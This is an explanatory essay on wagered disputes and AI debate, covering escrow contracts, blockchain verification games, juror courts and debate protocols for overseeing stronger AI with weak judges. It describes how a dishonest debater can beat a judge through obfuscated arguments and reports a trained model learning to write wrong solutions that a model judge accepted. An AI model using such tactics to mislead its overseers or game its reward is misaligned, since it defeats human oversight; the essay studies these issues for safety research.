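# Wagered disputes and AI debate: when honesty wins before a fallible judge

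## Verification games, wagered disputes and AI debate

In a wagered dispute, two parties each stake something on a judge ruling for them, and either may forfeit instead of contesting. Computer scientists have designed such disputes for online trade between strangers and for checking work on blockchains. AI debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, whose verdict sets their reward. The judge is a human or a weaker AI model. The designers of both want the side that is right to come out ahead. Whether it does depends partly on how often the judge is wrong, and for some simple disputes game theory gives an exact answer.

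### A dispute over a parcel

A seller agrees to post a lamp to a buyer for 100 euros. The buyer pays the money into escrow, where it stays until the trade is over. A week later, the buyer says the parcel never came, and the seller says it did. Assume that only the two of them know the truth.

Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, proposed a way to settle such a case without a trusted company. To complain, the buyer puts up a stake, λ. If the seller forfeits, the buyer gets back the price and her stake. If he contests, he puts up an equal stake, and a judge (Schwartzbach's word is "arbiter") looks at the evidence from both sides and picks a winner. The winner recovers their stake and takes the 100 euros, and the loser's stake goes to the judge as payment. The judge finds for the dishonest party with probability γ, the error rate, which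 the model assumes is the same whichever party is dishonest. Strictly, γ is an upper bound on the error rate that both parties believe in, since their opinion of the judge guides what they do.

Game theorists draw a situation like this as a tree and call it an extensive-form game. Each branching point is one player's turn, the branches are that player's available moves, and every end point has a payoff for each player. Here the seller moves first (send the lamp or keep it), then the buyer (complain or not), and after a complaint the seller moves again (contest or forfeit). A contested case is an end point whose payoffs are averaged over the judge's two possible verdicts, and the judge is not treated as a player.

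A strategy is a plan that names a move for every point where the player might have to act, including points the game never reaches. The seller's honest strategy is to send the lamp and contest only a false complaint, and the buyer's is to complain only if nothing arrives.

We can find out whether honesty pays by working back from the end of the game tree. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) sets out this procedure, called backward induction, as an algorithm. The algorithm takes a branching point that leads only to end points, picks the move with the highest payoff for the player choosing there, and replaces the point with the payoffs of that move. It repeats these steps until only the root is left. Suppose the stake is 100 euros, the lamp is worth 60 euros to the seller, and the judge errs one time in ten.

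- The lamp arrived and the buyer complains anyway. If the seller contests, he gains the price of 100 with probability 0.9 and loses his stake of 100 with probability 0.1, which averages to a gain of 80. Forfeiting gains him nothing, so he contests.
- The seller kept the lamp and the buyer complains. Now contesting gains him 100 with probability 0.1 and loses him 100 with probability 0.9, an average loss of 80. He forfeits.
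- One step earlier, a buyer who has the lamp can foresee that he would contest. A false complaint would leave her 80 euros worse off on average than silence. A buyer without the lamp can foresee that he would forfeit, so she complains and recovers her money.
- At the root, the seller compares sending the lamp (100 euros for something worth 60 to him) with keeping it (a complaint, a forfeit, and no gain). He sends it.

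Each of these choices is honest and strictly better than its alternative. The honest strategies therefore form the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone at any point in the game, including points never reached. Apt and Simon prove that backward induction produces exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of a finite game of this type.

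The requirement about points never reached rules out empty threats. Suppose the seller announces that he will contest every complaint, true or false, and then sends the lamp. His plan passes the older and weaker test of a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither player could do better by switching plans while the other's stays fixed, because a true complaint never comes up. But carrying out the threat would cost him 80 euros on average, so the buyer has no reason to believe it, and the plan is not subgame perfect. Subgame perfection assumes that players maximise their payoffs and expect each other to do the same. People often do not behave this way in the laboratory, as Apt and Simon point out for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

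The outcome for the lamp also depends on how often the judge errs. With the same stakes and an error rate γ of 0.6, an honest seller who contests loses 20 euros on average and a dishonest one gains 20. Schwartzbach proved that some stake makes the honest strategies the unique subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if γ is below one half.

### The verification game

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system for buying large computations through Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Because every one of them repeats every calculation, the network can reliably perform only small ones. In TrueBit, a participant called the solver does the large computation elsewhere and posts the answer with a deposit. Anyone who believes the answer is wrong can become the challenger by also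 putting up a deposit. The Ethereum network then acts as judge, and the design assumes that it makes no errors in the small computations it can perform.

It can still settle the dispute, because a computation is a sequence of steps. The solver and the challenger start from the same machine state and end in different ones, so there must be a first step at which their records differ, and the verification game finds it.

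1. The solver posts fingerprints of the machine's state at several evenly spaced times. A fingerprint is a short code that the solver calculates from the entire state, and it commits him to every detail of that state.
2. The challenger names the first fingerprint that differs from her own.
3. The judge checks that both moves follow the rules, and the players repeat the procedure inside the stretch between the last fingerprint they agree on and the first one they dispute.
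4. When a single step is left, the solver reveals the few pieces of memory which that step touches, with proof that they match his fingerprints. The judge carries out the step and rules.

With c fingerprints per round, a dispute over a computation of t steps takes log t / log c rounds. For example, ten fingerprints per round narrow a million steps to a single step in six rounds. A player who misses a deadline loses immediately. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the essential idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who were thinking of a customer who hires several cloud providers, at least one of which is honest.

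A two-round version for multiplying matrices, from Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that the task is to multiply A by B and that the solver posts C:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\44&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B. The bottom-left entry should be 3×5 + 4×7 = 43, so the solver's 44 is wrong. In the first round, the challenger points to that entry and posts the running totals 0, 15 and 43. The judge does no multiplication and checks only that the list starts at 0 and that the last number differs from 44. In the second round, the solver has to name a step where the running total goes wrong. The challenger added 3×5 to get from 0 to 15 and 4×7 to get from 15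 to 43. Both steps are correct, so the judge will reject his claim whichever step he names, and he loses.

Now suppose the solver had posted the correct 43 and the challenger objected. To get past the first check, she needs a list that ends in another number, such as 0, 15, 44. The solver points to the second step, the judge computes 15 + 4×7 = 43, and the solver wins. Because her final number was wrong, her list had to contain a false step, and the solver needed to find only one. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, but the judge would still have to do only one.

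The deposits make lying expensive. Jain and colleagues split a cheater's deposit among the parties harmed, and in TrueBit a challenger who raises a false alarm pays for the resources it used up. But deposits deter lying only if someone checks the work. If solvers are nearly always right, a checker who earns money only by finding errors will soon stop checking, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. TrueBit's remedy is to make solvers submit a deliberately wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks and to pay a jackpot to whoever reports it. The judge also has one small flaw: it may reject a valid challenge if two different states happen to share a fingerprint. Longer fingerprints make this rarer.

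Disputes of this kind now protect large sums. Arbitrum processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results back to it. According to Arbitrum's documentation, the two sides narrow a dispute to a single step in the same way, Ethereum checks that step, and the side with the false claim forfeits its whole bond. The current version went live on 12 February 2025 (*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, 2025). Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *One Node, Two Roles* that the required stake is at least 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and that the window for objections usually lasts a week.

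### AI debate

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate what a system does and making highly rated behaviour more common. This stops working when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping the raters by giving the system an opponent. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses, and each system learns by playing many games to raise its own chance of winning. After training, a user can take the answer without holding the debate. The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues left that assumption to be tested by experiment.

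One of their examples is effectively a verification game. Alice, the first debater, states how many prime numbers there are below some limit and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until the range holds a single number, which the judge tests. For example, there are 25 primes below 100, 15 of them under 50. If Alice claims 26 and puts the extra one in the upper half, then after about seven halvings she will have to defend a claim such as "91 is prime", which the judge can reject by noticing that 91 is 7 times 13.

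Most questions people want to put to an AI system do not break down like this. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The dispute is now much narrower than the original question, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe a claim about passport offices.

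The holiday debate is a contest between two rival answers. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled this format as a zero-sum extensive-form game. The debaters learn the state of the world, choose their answers simultaneously, and then alternate arguments until the judge divides the reward. Experimenters often assign the answers instead of letting the debaters choose. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement about a little-known technology and another copy a false one, let each speak three times, and asked judges which statement was correct.

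Other debates concern a single proposed answer. A proposer defends it, a critic challenges it, and the judge decides only whether to accept it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in both roles on mathematics problems. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged every solution eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic received the rest, so six favourable votes gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. When the proposer's solution is right, the critic can receive a reward under this rule only if the judge makes a mistake. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic first decide whether it agrees with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. Neither has to argue for a position it believes to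 be false, whereas one debater always has to when rival answers are assigned.

All of these judges can decide wrongly even with the whole case in front of them. Narrowing the dispute gets around the limited computing power of TrueBit's judge, which is never wrong apart from rare fingerprint collisions. The dispute over the lamp can't be narrowed to a step that a program can check, because, as Schwartzbach observes, no program can establish whether a parcel reached a door. Somebody has to weigh a courier's receipt against the buyer's word. Judges of AI debates are in the same position. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where about half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, people still chose the false statement about 42 percent of the time after reading a debate. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions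 that their model judge accepted. Whether honesty is the better strategy depends on how often such judges err and in whose favour.

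## The view that a stake and a better-than-even judge are enough

One answer is that a judge only has to be right more often than wrong, as long as each side stands to lose something by contesting. Schwartzbach's escrow contract is the clearest support for this view, because the claim is proved there as a theorem. In the lamp example, the contract worked at one price and one stake. Replacing those numbers with variables lets us work out which stakes keep the parties honest, how much a dishonest move costs them, and why the threshold for the judge's accuracy is one half.

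### The contract and its payoffs

A buyer and a seller agree on a price x for an item. The item is worth y to the buyer and x′ to the seller, with y > x > x′, since otherwise one of them would have no reason to trade. They also set a stake λ.

The moves are the same as in the lamp dispute. The contract is a program on a blockchain that holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules. In a contested case, the winner receives x + λ and the judge receives the other λ. A buyer who misses her deadline is treated as accepting, and a seller who misses his forfeits.

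The game has six possible endings. The table gives each party's average gain when the judge's error rate is γ.

| Ending | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sends; buyer accepts | y − x | x − x′ |
| Sends; buyer complains; seller forfeits | y | −x′ |
| Sends; buyer complains; seller contests | y − (x + λ)(1 − γ) | x(1 − γ) − λγ − x′ |
| Keeps; buyer stays silent | −x | x |
| Keeps; buyer complains; seller forfeits | 0 | 0 |
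| Keeps; buyer complains; seller contests | −(x + λ)γ | xγ − λ(1 − γ) |

### Where one half comes from

The seller's choice after a complaint determines which stakes work. If he sent the item, it is gone whatever he does next, so he should contest whenever contesting gains him money on average:

$$x(1-\gamma)-\lambda\gamma>0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda<\frac{x(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

If he kept the item, the contract should make him forfeit, so contesting has to lose him money:

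$$x\gamma-\lambda(1-\gamma)<0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda>\frac{x\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The stake must therefore lie between xγ/(1−γ) and x(1−γ)/γ. Such a stake exists only if γ² < (1−γ)², that is, if γ is below one half.

An honest seller and a dishonest one face the same bet, in which they win x or lose λ, because the contract's terms can't depend on which seller is honest. They differ only in their chance of winning, so a stake can attract the honest seller and deter the dishonest one only if the honest seller is more likely to win.

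For a price of 100 euros, the range narrows quickly as the judge gets worse:

| Error rate γ | Lowest stake | Highest stake | Cost of a dishonest move in the dispute, with a stake of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 900 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 233 | 40 |
| 0.45 | 82 | 122 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 96 | 104 | 2 |

Suppose γ is 0.3 and the parties choose a stake of only 20 euros. A seller who kept the lamp gains 30 − 14 = 16 euros on average by contesting, so he contests a true complaint. If they choose 300 euros, a seller who sent the lamp loses 90 − 70 = 20 euros on average by contesting, so he gives in to a false complaint, and the buyer ends up with both the lamp and the money. The seller expects this, so he never sends the lamp.

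A stake λ equal to the price x lies inside the range for every error rate γ below one half. The parties can therefore use this stake without knowing γ, as long as both are confident it is below one half.

Setting the stake at λ = x also gives the largest margin, ε, which is the least a player loses by departing from honest play. Schwartzbach wants the margin to be large because people have motives that the payoffs leave out. A seller might contest out of spite, for example, if it only costs him two euros. Raising the stake makes contesting less attractive to both honest and dishonest sellers. At λ = x, the honest seller's incentive to contest equals the dishonest seller's incentive not to, and each is worth x(1 − 2γ). Schwartzbach states this as the margin of the whole contract.

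The margin in favour of honesty is x(1 − 2γ) throughout only if the seller's profit, x − x′, is at least that large, because that profit is all he gives up by not sending the item. In the lamp example, with γ at 0.1, a dishonest move in the dispute costs 80 euros, but keeping the lamp costs the seller only the 40 euros of profit he would have made. Honest play remains the only subgame perfect equilibrium either way, because any profit is enough to make sending the item the better choice.

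### A payoff that needs correcting

One entry in the table differs from Schwartzbach's. A buyer who receives the lamp, complains anyway and loses before the judge forfeits the price and her stake but keeps the lamp. Schwartzbach multiplies the lamp's value by her chance of winning, which gives yγ − (x + λ)(1 − γ), as though she had to return the lamp if she lost. The first term should be y.

This makes lying more attractive than he calculated, so it could in principle have broken the proof. A buyer with the lamp should prefer accepting to complaining:

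$$y-x>y-(x+\lambda)(1-\gamma)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda>\frac{x\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The y cancels, leaving the same lower bound that the dishonest seller had already imposed, so the theorem still holds. But the correction changes what happens when the stake is too small. With γ at 0.3 and a stake of 20, the buyer gains 16 euros on average by making a false complaint, and the seller gains the same by contesting a true one.

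*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) uses this stricter inequality in a later proof about threats. A seller's threat to contest every complaint is normally empty. But on a blockchain, he could publish a program that contests automatically and that he cannot stop. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the honest outcome survives even when both parties can make such commitments, in either order, and each program can react to the other.

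Suppose a seller keeps the lamp and has committed to contesting any complaint. With a stake of 100 and γ at 0.3, a buyer who complains loses 200 euros with probability 0.3, or 60 on average. Staying silent costs her 100 for certain, so she complains and the threat gains him nothing. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's rival escrow contract for digital goods is vulnerable to this kind of threat. The seller can commit to sending a worthless file unless the buyer commits to disputing the genuine one and so losing her deposit. She gives in if the file is worth more to her than the price and the deposit together.

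### Changing the prizes and penalties

Perhaps a cleverer set of payments could make do with a worse judge. Schwartzbach tried several.

The first pays the loser's stake to the winner. The honest seller now has more to win, so a large stake no longer deters him and λ no longer has an upper limit. The designer can make a dishonest move in the dispute as expensive as she likes. But the dishonest seller also has more to win, so the stake has to be larger. A margin of ε requires λ = (xγ + ε)/(1 − 2γ). With a price of 100 and γ at 0.3, keeping the margin at 40 takes a stake of 175 instead of 100. At γ = 0.45, even a margin of 10 takes a stake of 550. The judge's fee also has to come from somewhere else.

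The contract could instead keep both stakes. Contesting then costs λ whatever the verdict, and the stake has to lie between xγ and x(1 − γ). A stake half as large is enough, but the margin also halves, to 20 euros in the same example. An honest party who wins before the judge is still 50 euros out of pocket.

Blockchains also charge fees. If each move costs τ, the margin at λ = x falls to x(1 − 2γ) − τ, and the seller will send the item only if his profit exceeds τ. With γ at 0.45, a 10-euro fee on a 100-euro sale removes the incentive.

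All three versions need γ below one half, and so does any other choice of payments that depends only on who wins. Let ω be what the seller gains by contesting and winning, and ℓ what he loses by contesting and losing. We want the honest seller to contest and the dishonest one to forfeit:

$$\omega(1-\gamma)-\ell\gamma>0>\omega\gamma-\ell(1-\gamma)$$

Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives (ω + ℓ)(1 − 2γ) > 0. If winning is better than losing, ω + ℓ is positive, so 1 − 2γ must also be positive and γ is below one half. The assumption printed in Schwartzbach's paper, −ω > ℓ, has a sign error that would make ω + ℓ negative and reverse the conclusion.

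If everyone knew that the judge was wrong 60 percent of the time, the contract could pay whichever side the judge rejected, which would cut the error rate from 0.6 to 0.4. The argument also assumes that the judge errs equally often against buyers and sellers. A judge who errs more often against one side has to meet a different condition.

A judge who is right exactly half the time could be replaced by a coin toss, and Schwartzbach describes a way to toss the coin without trusting anyone. The seller posts a random bit in sealed form, the buyer posts one openly, and the seller then unseals his. The two bits together decide the winner, and a seller who refuses to unseal his bit loses. This would suit anonymous traders, who can't submit a courier's receipt without revealing who they are.

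If the judge decides by coin toss and the stake equals the price, a seller who contests is as likely to win 100 euros as to lose 100, whether or not he sent the lamp. Honest play is still an equilibrium, but nothing makes it better than the alternatives. In another equilibrium, the seller would forfeit to any complaint and the buyer would complain even if she had received the lamp, so the seller does not send it.

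### From one trade to other disputes

Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, asked what payments can achieve in any finite game. Without access to the players' actions, the payment scheme charges or rewards each player based on a signal whose probabilities depend on how the game ended. He proved that such a scheme can produce any payoffs the designer wants only if the signals reveal essentially everything that happened. More precisely, no ending's list of signal probabilities may be a weighted sum of the other endings' lists.

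A designer who only wants honest trade needs less, but the judge's verdict must still carry some information. With an error rate of 0.1, the verdict goes against the seller with probability 0.9 if he kept the item and 0.1 if he sent it. With an error rate of one half, both probabilities are 0.5. The verdict then provides no information about what he did, so no payment based on it can treat an honest seller differently from a dishonest one.

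Schwartzbach works out deposits for the sale of an item at 100 dollars when it is worth 50 to the seller and the judge's error rate is 0.1. Before the trade begins, the buyer has to deposit 225 dollars and the seller about 56. Every dishonest move then costs at least 100 dollars, including the seller's decision to keep the item. His formulas have 1 − 2γ in the denominator, where γ is the error rate, so the deposits grow without limit as γ approaches one half. At an error rate of 0.4 they are 600 and 150 dollars. He also proved that in any scheme that pays out no more than it takes in, the largest deposit has to grow at least in proportion to the margin.

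The idea has since spread to work that is hard to check. In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose a protocol in which AI agents or people take on jobs such as auditing a program, reviewing a change to open-source code or evaluating an AI model. A solver posts a bond and submits a result with supporting evidence. For a fixed time, anyone can challenge the result by posting a bond and arguing that it is wrong. A verifier, who also has a bond at risk, then rules for one side. Others can challenge the ruling, and the process ends when no one challenges the latest result or ruling before its deadline.

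The protocol requires the bond B to exceed F/Pₑ, where F is the cost of mounting a challenge and Pₑ is the estimated probability that the result contains an error. If a proper check of an audit costs 200 dollars and one audit in twenty is faulty, the bond has to exceed 4,000 dollars before challenging pays on average. Shi and Joo conclude that truthful work is a Nash equilibrium when the bond meets this condition.

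The condition does not establish that much, because it compares the bond with the challenger's costs and leaves out what the solver gains by cheating. Shi and Joo also use Pₑ for a different quantity, the chance that someone challenges a wrong result. Suppose that chance is also one in twenty and the bond is 5,000 dollars. A solver who fakes the audit loses 250 dollars on average, which won't deter him if faking it saves 1,000 dollars. As solvers behave better, Pₑ falls and the bond has to be larger, which is the verifier's dilemma again. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to look for errors whether or not they expect to find any, much as TrueBit pays jackpots.

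Shi and Joo also leave out the verifier's error rate, γ. They assume that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost, and they restrict the protocol to tasks where this is practical. Including γ brings back Schwartzbach's lower bound. A challenger who knows that the work is sound wins the solver's bond with probability γ and loses her own with probability 1 − γ. Ignoring the cost of the challenge, she profits from attacking good work unless her bond is at least γ/(1 − γ) times the solver's. Appeals help only if the later verifiers don't make the same mistakes, which is why Shi and Joo ask for verifiers who are independent and differ in how they judge. They expect better language models to make errors cheaper to find, which would lower F, but whether γ would also fall depends on who is judging.

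### What the proof takes for granted

Schwartzbach's result is a theorem about a small game, and several of its assumptions do a lot of work.

**The error rate is fixed.** The evidence the parties submit doesn't change γ. They can't improve their chances by spending more on a case or by practicing how to persuade this particular judge. They also need to know an upper limit on γ, but not its exact value, because both inequalities become easier to satisfy as γ falls. If the buyer and the seller disagree about the limit, the contract uses the higher one.

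The view assumes that **both parties know the truth**, because the buyer has the lamp if the seller sent it. In practice, couriers sometimes lose parcels. The seller then knows that he posted the lamp, the buyer knows that it never came, and both have good reason to expect the judge to believe them. They contest the dispute, and one of them loses a stake despite being honest.

**The parties are risk-neutral**, meaning they care only about average gains. Suppose instead that losing 100 euros hurts a seller as much as gaining 200 would please him. With γ at 0.4 and a stake of 100, an honest seller weighs an expected gain of 60 against an expected loss that feels like 80, so he forfeits. Halving the stake would fix this, since he would then weigh 60 against 40, while a dishonest seller would weigh 40 against 60. Loss aversion therefore need not change the one-half condition, but the designer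 needs to know how strong it is and whether both parties share it. How people and AI systems respond to stakes in practice is a separate question.

Schwartzbach's 2021 paper explicitly assumes that players value every outcome at some amount of money, so a large enough payment can always change what they prefer. This assumption excludes a seller who would pay anything to avoid admitting fault.

The model also leaves out the judge's own incentives. In the model, nobody bribes him, and he reads the evidence equally carefully whatever his fee. Both are hard to take for granted when the judge is a group of strangers on the internet.

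### Has anyone measured Kleros?

In 2020, Schwartzbach's best candidate for a judge that errs less than half the time was Kleros, a court that runs on Ethereum. People who want to serve as jurors stake tokens, and the system draws a panel at random, with better odds for those who stake more. The jurors read the evidence and vote in secret. Those who vote with the majority earn fees and a share of the stakes that the minority loses.

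A juror therefore tries to vote as the others will. The designers hope that the truth will be what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a choice that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to pick it. Schwartzbach noted that nobody had studied the court's error rate, so this was a conjecture.

Jurors' accuracy still appears to be an assumption. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), which proposes a similar court on another blockchain, reports that Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. But it doesn't report how many Kleros got right, and its own analysis assumes a level of juror accuracy. The assumption matters a great deal because an appeal sends the case to a larger panel. If jurors err independently 30 percent of the time, a panel of three reaches the wrong verdict in about 22 percent of cases and a panel of 31 in about 1 percent. If they err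 60 percent of the time, going from three jurors to 31 raises the panel's error rate from 65 to about 87 percent. Jurors who read the same misleading evidence don't err independently, so enlarging the panel then changes the error rate less than these figures suggest.

Theoretical work since 2020 shows what a good error rate would depend on. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) models jurors who don't care about the verdict and would rather avoid the effort of studying the evidence. More effort brings well-informed jurors closer to the truth and takes misinformed jurors further from it, and no juror knows which kind they are. Each juror's payment depends only on how many others voted the same way. It is therefore always an equilibrium for nobody to do any work, because a juror gains nothing by studying the evidence if everyone else is guessing.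 Since payments depend only on agreement, every equilibrium that probably gives the right verdict also has a mirror image in which everyone votes the other way, and that one gives the wrong verdict with the same probability.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach then simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds to see which equilibrium they would reach. When the payments were too small, the verdicts were mostly random. Above a threshold, the court became reliably right if enough jurors were well informed and reliably wrong if too few were. The jurors also had to put in reasonable effort at the start. Schwartzbach's paper on payment schemes cites this as showing that Kleros can achieve an error rate below one half under reasonable assumptions about jurors. That is fair, but one of those assumptions is that the jurors are well informed on average, which is close to what we wanted to find out.

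There are reasons to doubt this view for the cases that matter. Hochgürtel points out in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that parties tend to settle when the answer is obvious, so the disputes that reach a jury often have no focal point. When there is one, it may be a shared prejudice or misunderstanding. A juror who sees the mistake but expects the others to make it still does best by voting with them. Large stakeholders can also swing a vote. Schuh describes a case from March 2025 in which someone with about a quarter of the voting power in UMA, another blockchain voting system, changed the outcome of a $7 million bet. UMA weights votes by tokens and doesn't draw a jury, so the case isn't evidence about Kleros itself.

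The closest thing to a test used 99 real complaints that Kleros jurors had already decided, all brought by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, the founder of Kleros, and two colleagues report giving the same cases and instructions to AI models. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to what the human jurors had decided. The next version, Opus 4.8, decided 11 cases differently from Opus 4.7, 10 of them in the company's favour. If each complaint had one right answer, one of the two versions was wrong in each of those 11 cases. But nobody knew independently which complaints were justified, so the comparison gives no error rate for the models or the jurors.

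## The view that the rules of debate give the honest side its advantage

Irving and colleagues' proposal relies on the rules of debate, and neither debater puts up a stake. The rules set who speaks when, what each side has to commit to, and how small a question finally reaches the judge. On this view, good rules make a false answer harder to defend than a true one, so honesty can win before a judge who could not have answered the original question. Supporters of this view also have theorems, some of which have stronger guarantees than Schwartzbach's.

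### What an opponent adds

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium.

They supported the assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems take to solve. Replace the human judge with a fast program H that reads a statement and answers yes or no. On its own, H can settle only easy questions. If Alice shows it a solution x, it can settle any question whose solutions are easy to check, as with a sudoku. If Bob may then reply with an objection y, Alice is right when she has an argument that survives every reply:

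$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Debates with more turns can settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who should win a game of Go with a limit on turns. An amateur who can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good can still count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

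The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. In the prime-counting example, forty halvings would narrow a range of a trillion numbers to a single number. If Alice's total is correct, Bob has no false half to pick, so she wins whatever he does.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Then two debating programs took turns revealing pixels, one in support of the true digit and the other in support of a false one. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest side won on 88.9 percent of the pictures, even though a picture counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar could leave its digit open, the honest side won on 74.4 percent. The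 judge was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the rule. Unlike debaters who argue in words, however, neither program could lie about the pixels it revealed.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a liar has a way to win.

Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one, which she can do without knowing the factors herself. At least one of these claims is false, and Bob has to say which. To know, he would have to factor the number. Nobody can do that for numbers of this kind in any reasonable time, and the security of RSA encryption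 depends on this. If Alice splits the remaining range in half at every turn and Bob guesses which half contains a factor, he has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, and the honest debater knows that the argument has a flaw but can't find it with reasonable effort. He can only tell the judge that one of the steps must be wrong, which a liar could also say about a sound argument. Lying then takes less effort than refuting the lie, the opposite of what the 2018 proposal assumed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments appeared naturally in earlier debate experiments, and they expect some kinds of debate to tend towards them.

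### Writing out every step

One solution is to stop Alice from leaving anything implicit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed these rules:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
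3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Alice can no longer offer "there is no factor in this range" as a step, because nobody could check it at a glance. She would have to write out the divisions, and there are far too many. Bob can find any false step by reading through the argument, so his work is roughly proportional to its length, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The judge answers only one question, however long the argument is. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the savings for both the honest debater and the judge.

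People often disagree about matters of judgment, so a second version of the rules has Alice predict what share of them would say yes. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. She predicts that three quarters of people would call the flaw clear. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

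In this version the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and the majority verdict of 101 such debates would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. This calculation works because the proof treats every human answer as an independent draw. The number of answers required rises with the square of a quantity K, which measures how far the conclusion can move when individual answers shift slightly. For an argument that depends on every one of its steps, K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the method saves nothing.

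*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may solve a problem in a few steps that no person could judge, while the version that people can check may be too long to produce. If an argument has 1,000 steps, and each needs another 1,000 to justify it to a person, the full version has a million steps. A recursive debate needs only about 2,000, because it expands only the step that Bob disputes. But Bob now has to know which of the original thousand to dispute, and a liar can again arrange the argument so that he doesn't.

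### Letting the critic be unsure

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains or loses according to how far off it was.

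Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob says 90 percent for each. Alice picks one, says that his estimate is too low, and the judge checks the subclaim. She gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false:

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0$$

Saying that the estimate is too high also gains her nothing on average. She would have to know where the hidden flaw is to profit from it. In a longer debate, the human judge settles only the last round. The earlier rounds test whether Bob's estimate for a claim agrees with his estimates for its subclaims.

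Unfortunately, Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can insist that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He is then entirely wrong about the conclusion, but the probability he gives each subclaim is off by only ten percentage points, so Alice can expose only a small error on any subclaim she challenges.

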